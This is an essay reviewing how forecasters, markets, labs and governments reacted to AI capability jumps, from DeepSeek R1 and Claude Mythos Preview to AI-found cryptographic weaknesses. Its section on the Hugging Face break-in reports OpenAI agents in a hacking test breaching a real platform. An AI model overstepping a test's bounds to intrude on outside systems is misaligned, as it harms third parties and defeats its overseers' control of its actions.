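Neither source is a full count, and Meta was reporting on its own platforms. Still, the predicted flood of fakes did not come. Forecasters were right that fakes would become easy to make, but a fake changes an election only if many voters see it, believe it and vote differently because of it. A shortage of misleading material was also never the main obstacle to swaying voters, since putting a misleading caption on a real photograph takes little effort.

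Forecasters who had to give numbers were less alarmed about another kind of misuse. In May 2023, Metaculus opened the question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). The 84 forecasters gave about a 1% chance that such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and it did not happen. On a companion question, *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed* (dschwarz and will_aldred), the median was 5% but the mean was 10%, so a minority considered the theft much more likely than the rest did.

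The 1% looks like a good forecast, but we can hardly tell a careful forecaster from a fairly worried one when the only evidence is that one event didn't happen, as with forecasts of an epidemic.

### DeepSeek R1

Share prices moved little in the week after R1's release. Then, on 27 January 2025, with DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's US download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that point. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese lab could build a leading model so cheaply, the industry might need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

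Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, predicted the opposite that same day, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when they use it more efficiently. He was right about demand, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Nadella was not a neutral forecaster, since Microsoft was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. Investors who sold on 27 January had already had a week to read DeepSeek's paper.

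Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the next day but did not close above their earlier level until June, partly because President Trump's tariffs had pushed down the whole market in the spring. A forecast that the shares would fully recover would have been correct if it allowed six months, but not if it allowed only one.

OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, 11 days after DeepSeek released R1. R1 probably didn't prompt the release, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away before R1 came out. DeepSeek more likely influenced OpenAI's slower shift toward open models. On 31 January Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August it released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

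Privacy and security officials acted faster on DeepSeek than they had on ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek after 10 days, and Australia banned it from government devices after 15. Both used powers they already had, and the Italian authority had restricted ChatGPT in much the same way two years earlier. A forecaster who looked up that precedent could have predicted the Italian restriction on DeepSeek.

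Export controls were a harder subject. Some commentators took R1 as proof that American limits on selling chips to China had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's costs were close to the existing trend and that the limits now mattered more than ever. He was recommending a policy, not predicting one. The government then did the following:

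| Date | American policy on AI chips | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Publishes a rule limiting chip sales to most countries, five days before R1 | Tighter |
| 9 April 2025 | Tells Nvidia it needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| 13 May 2025 | Announces that it will withdraw the January rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Assures Nvidia that it will grant licences for the H20 | Looser |
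| December 2025 | Says it will allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China | Looser |

Someone who predicted in January 2025 that R1 would lead to tighter controls on China would have looked right after three months but wrong after six. Trade negotiations with China probably explain the reversal better than anything DeepSeek did. The forecaster would have needed a view of American trade policy as well as AI, and the same problem affects any forecast of a government's reaction beyond the first few weeks.

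Security researchers quickly showed that R1 refused very few harmful requests, and some expected criminals to take advantage. But in the best-known case of AI-run espionage that year, the hackers used Claude, a closed model made by Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. Misuse of R1 would have been harder to notice, because the developer of an open-weight model can't watch what people do with it. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which misuse gets detected than of which kind of model criminals prefer.

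### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic accidentally leaked a blog post about Mythos Preview roughly two weeks before the model's launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would give the model only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software. Carvao (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the partners and says Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits for the model.

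Other labs differed over whether to follow this example. Forrester's *Project Glasswing* had warned that competitors might be less willing to hold back a model that cost billions of dollars to train. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, but it had less reason for caution, since Epoch AI found the model only two to three months ahead of the trend in hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Z.ai had also delayed GLM-5.3, but only briefly. All of this is compatible with Forrester's forecast, which was only that rivals "may not" show restraint.

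Officials mostly issued warnings. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told companies that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away, not years. By then discussion had moved on to Anthropic's newer models, so the warning was not purely a reaction to Mythos Preview. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

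Both warnings were reasonable about the spread of the ability, since GLM-5.3's weights were public by mid-September. As forecasts of attacks, though, they are almost impossible to prove wrong, because "months" has no end date. The second warning, in August, that only months remained did not test the first one, in June.

BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* came closer to a forecast that someone could score. BISI, a British research institute, used the verbal scale of probability familiar from British intelligence reports. If it meant the words in their official sense, its forecasts for the first three months were these:

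| Forecast | BISI's words | Official meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders find flaws in software much faster | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Organisations struggle to fix flaws as fast as people find them | Likely | 55–75% |
| No immediate surge in large AI-driven attacks | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |

The first forecast was right. Firefox had more security bugs in April 2026 than in the previous 15 months combined, according to the title of a post listed in the *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*. That is more than 15 times the earlier monthly average, and it excludes the thousands of flaws that Glasswing's other partners found.

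The second was probably right as well, but it is harder to check, because after one team finds a flaw, every organisation that uses the software has to fix it. Rushed updates also cause problems. In November the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the US director of national intelligence blamed a National Security Agency outage on the hurry to patch.

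In its third forecast, BISI gave a 40% to 50% chance of no surge, which means it considered a surge slightly more likely than not. It is difficult to tell whether one occurred, because victims often cannot tell whether an intruder used AI, and BISI did not specify how many attacks would count as a surge. The most prominent AI break-in of the period, at Hugging Face in July, was not the criminal attack that most people had in mind.

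Some later alarms turned out to be exaggerated. In October researchers disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and people feared that much of the internet would go dark. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, reports that hackers found the flaws much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. Other commentators made no firm prediction. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, thought it unclear whether defenders would win the race. That was probably an honest assessment, but it can't be scored as a forecast.

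Forrester expected many of the effects to appear over months or years, in changed prices and missing data rather than in headlines. Insurers are a good place to look for these effects. The Casualty Actuarial Society published advice that actuaries might revisit their assumptions about how often attacks occur, since a model like Mythos could let less skilled people carry them out. If insurers do so, their premiums will reflect a regularly updated forecast of AI misuse, which they have a financial incentive to get right.

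### The weaknesses in cryptography

The jump announced on 5 December is harder to date than the other three. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" and had promptly told the US government. The companies are withholding the exact dates. Several of the most visible reactions came before the statement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
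|---|---|
| June | President Trump orders federal agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers, on a fixed timetable |
| 28 July | Anthropic announces that Mythos Preview has helped weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) tells operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the change |
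| 3 December | Bitcoin falls by more than 10% |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the discoveries, and bitcoin falls below $41,000 |

Much of the reaction came before 5 December, so measuring from that date would miss it. A question about the market's reaction would have to start on 2 December, and one about the government's reaction would have to start on a date that only the labs and some officials know.

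*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" on the same day that the NSA urged faster action. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should move by the end of 2030, and used the American advisory to remind organisations of the dates.

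Most of the advice, then, was to carry out an old plan sooner. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that a rule already due to start on 1 January required new purchases for national security systems to be quantum-resistant, and that Google had set itself a deadline of 2029. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Accounts of the federal deadline differ. Otto says the June order moved it from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin say agencies have until 2035 to finish but must protect their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography.

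In July, after the attack on HAWK, the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). He allowed for one exception, that AI might undermine all the hard problems on which cryptography depends. With that caveat, his view has held up so far. Anthropic's November research lowered the company's confidence in the mathematics of two replacement standards. However, Anthropic had found in July that its HAWK and related results affected no systems in use, and the December weaknesses do not affect the new standards.

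Companies reacted faster than governments changed their deadlines. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that overnight on 2 December, Apple, Amazon, Google and five others urged everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography "as soon as possible". Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Investors sold bitcoin, which depends on an older kind of cryptography. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026) reports that bitcoin fell 15% in the 48 hours to Friday morning, while prices rose for cybersecurity shares and several digital currencies that advertise protection against quantum computers. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that Saturday's low was about a third below Tuesday's high.

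*Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the price a prediction market on whether bitcoin's developers would upgrade it in time. In the simplest version, bitcoin keeps its full value if they succeed and becomes worthless if they fail. A fall of a third would then mean the chance of success had also fallen by a third, perhaps from 90% to 60%.

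That reading relies too heavily on the price. Part of Friday's fall may have come from a false rumour that OpenAI had proved ordinary computers can efficiently do everything a quantum computer can, which OpenAI denied that evening. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026) also cites difficult economic conditions, and the price had been falling for months. Professional forecasts were well above the market price. On Friday, Standard Chartered halved its 2027 forecast to $100,000, which was still more than twice Saturday's price.

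Sabin sees a cycle in these scares. Rumours spread, prominent people amplify them, and days later officials explain that the discovery is less dire than rumoured. This makes the first week of an aftermath somewhat predictable, but a forecaster who relied on the cycle would discount every alarm, even justified ones.

No attack using the new weaknesses is publicly known, and Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit them. But the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. An intelligence agency that could read it would keep quiet, so a question about misuse within 12 months could easily resolve "no" even if serious misuse had occurred. Other parts of the aftermath have clear deadlines. Six technology companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Inquisitr, and by July 2027 outsiders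 will be able to ask whether the two labs have finished their own switch.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Governments took legal action in response, unlike in the official reactions to Mythos Preview described above. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this and other breaches led some officials and technology leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. On 26 August, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

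By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

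Earlier cases show the same difference. Italy's data protection authority issued its order against ChatGPT ten days after a leak on 20 March 2023 exposed some users' data, and it cited the leak. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in a primary. American regulators confirmed 18 days later that the existing law on automated calls covered AI voices.

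Incidents seem to speed up the enforcement of existing law because they give officials a victim, a company to hold responsible and usually a law the company may have broken. Officials have none of these when a model could do harm but hasn't. The largest new law in this record, the EU's, got stricter after ChatGPT without any disaster, so new capabilities can also lead legislators to act, though more slowly.

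The comparison has two weaknesses. The break-in itself showed what the agents could do, so officials may have reacted to that ability as well as the damage. The Commission also gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, within weeks of the break-in, and would not have had them if the same incident had happened a year earlier. Some lawyers argue that the companies' tests are still outside those powers because of an exemption for research.

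The Commission's powers under the AI Act came from the EU's reaction to ChatGPT and from earlier drafting. The aftermath of one jump can therefore determine how a government can respond to the next. This part is unusually easy to forecast, since anyone who read the Act in 2024 could have found the date when those powers would begin.

### Which reactions recurred

The table counts days from each public release, and for the cryptographic weaknesses from 2 December.

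| Reaction | How soon | Could forecasters have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival offers something similar | ChatGPT: 68 days; R1: 11 days; Mythos Preview: within the month | Yes, and some of the products were already in preparation |
| Officials issue a warning or restriction | ChatGPT: 120 days; R1: 10 days; Mythos Preview: about two to three months; cryptography: same day | Yes in general, and Italy's action on R1 had a close precedent |
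| Governments make binding rules | ChatGPT: 258 days in China, over two and a half years in the EU; R1: 79 days in the US, then a partial reversal | The EU's direction, but not the American reversals |
| A well-known asset loses much of its value | ChatGPT: 70 days; R1: 7 days; cryptography: 1 day | The timing and size were very hard to foresee |
| A lab restricts access to a dangerous ability | Mythos Preview: at launch; OpenAI's Astra: 147 days later | Yes: *AI 2027* had a lab doing this in January 2027 |
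| People misuse the ability on a large scale | Far less than feared in the 2024 elections; unclear for R1 and Mythos Preview | Often predicted, rarely with a number and a deadline |

The best forecasts in this record were about what companies and agencies would do with products or powers they already had. Forecasts that depended on prices, trade policy, or whether strangers would commit crimes were worse. Few people wrote down a probability and a deadline beforehand, so most of the successes are successes only in hindsight.

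The record is also far too small and selective to supply base rates. Officials issued a warning or restriction within six months in all four cases, so Laplace's rule would give an 83% chance for the next jump, with a 90% interval from 55% to 99%. That interval assumes a fair sample, and these four are famous partly because people reacted to them. Suppose officials really react to only 30% of jumps, but a jump that provokes them is ten times as likely to become famous. Among famous jumps, the share with an official reaction would be

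$$\frac{0.3 \times 10}{0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 81\%$$

and four out of four would happen 43% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 is the kind of case the list leaves out. In 2020 it surprised many researchers with how much better it wrote than its predecessor, but no government rushed to restrict it, and most people first heard of the technology two and a half years later, when OpenAI put a version of it in a chat window.
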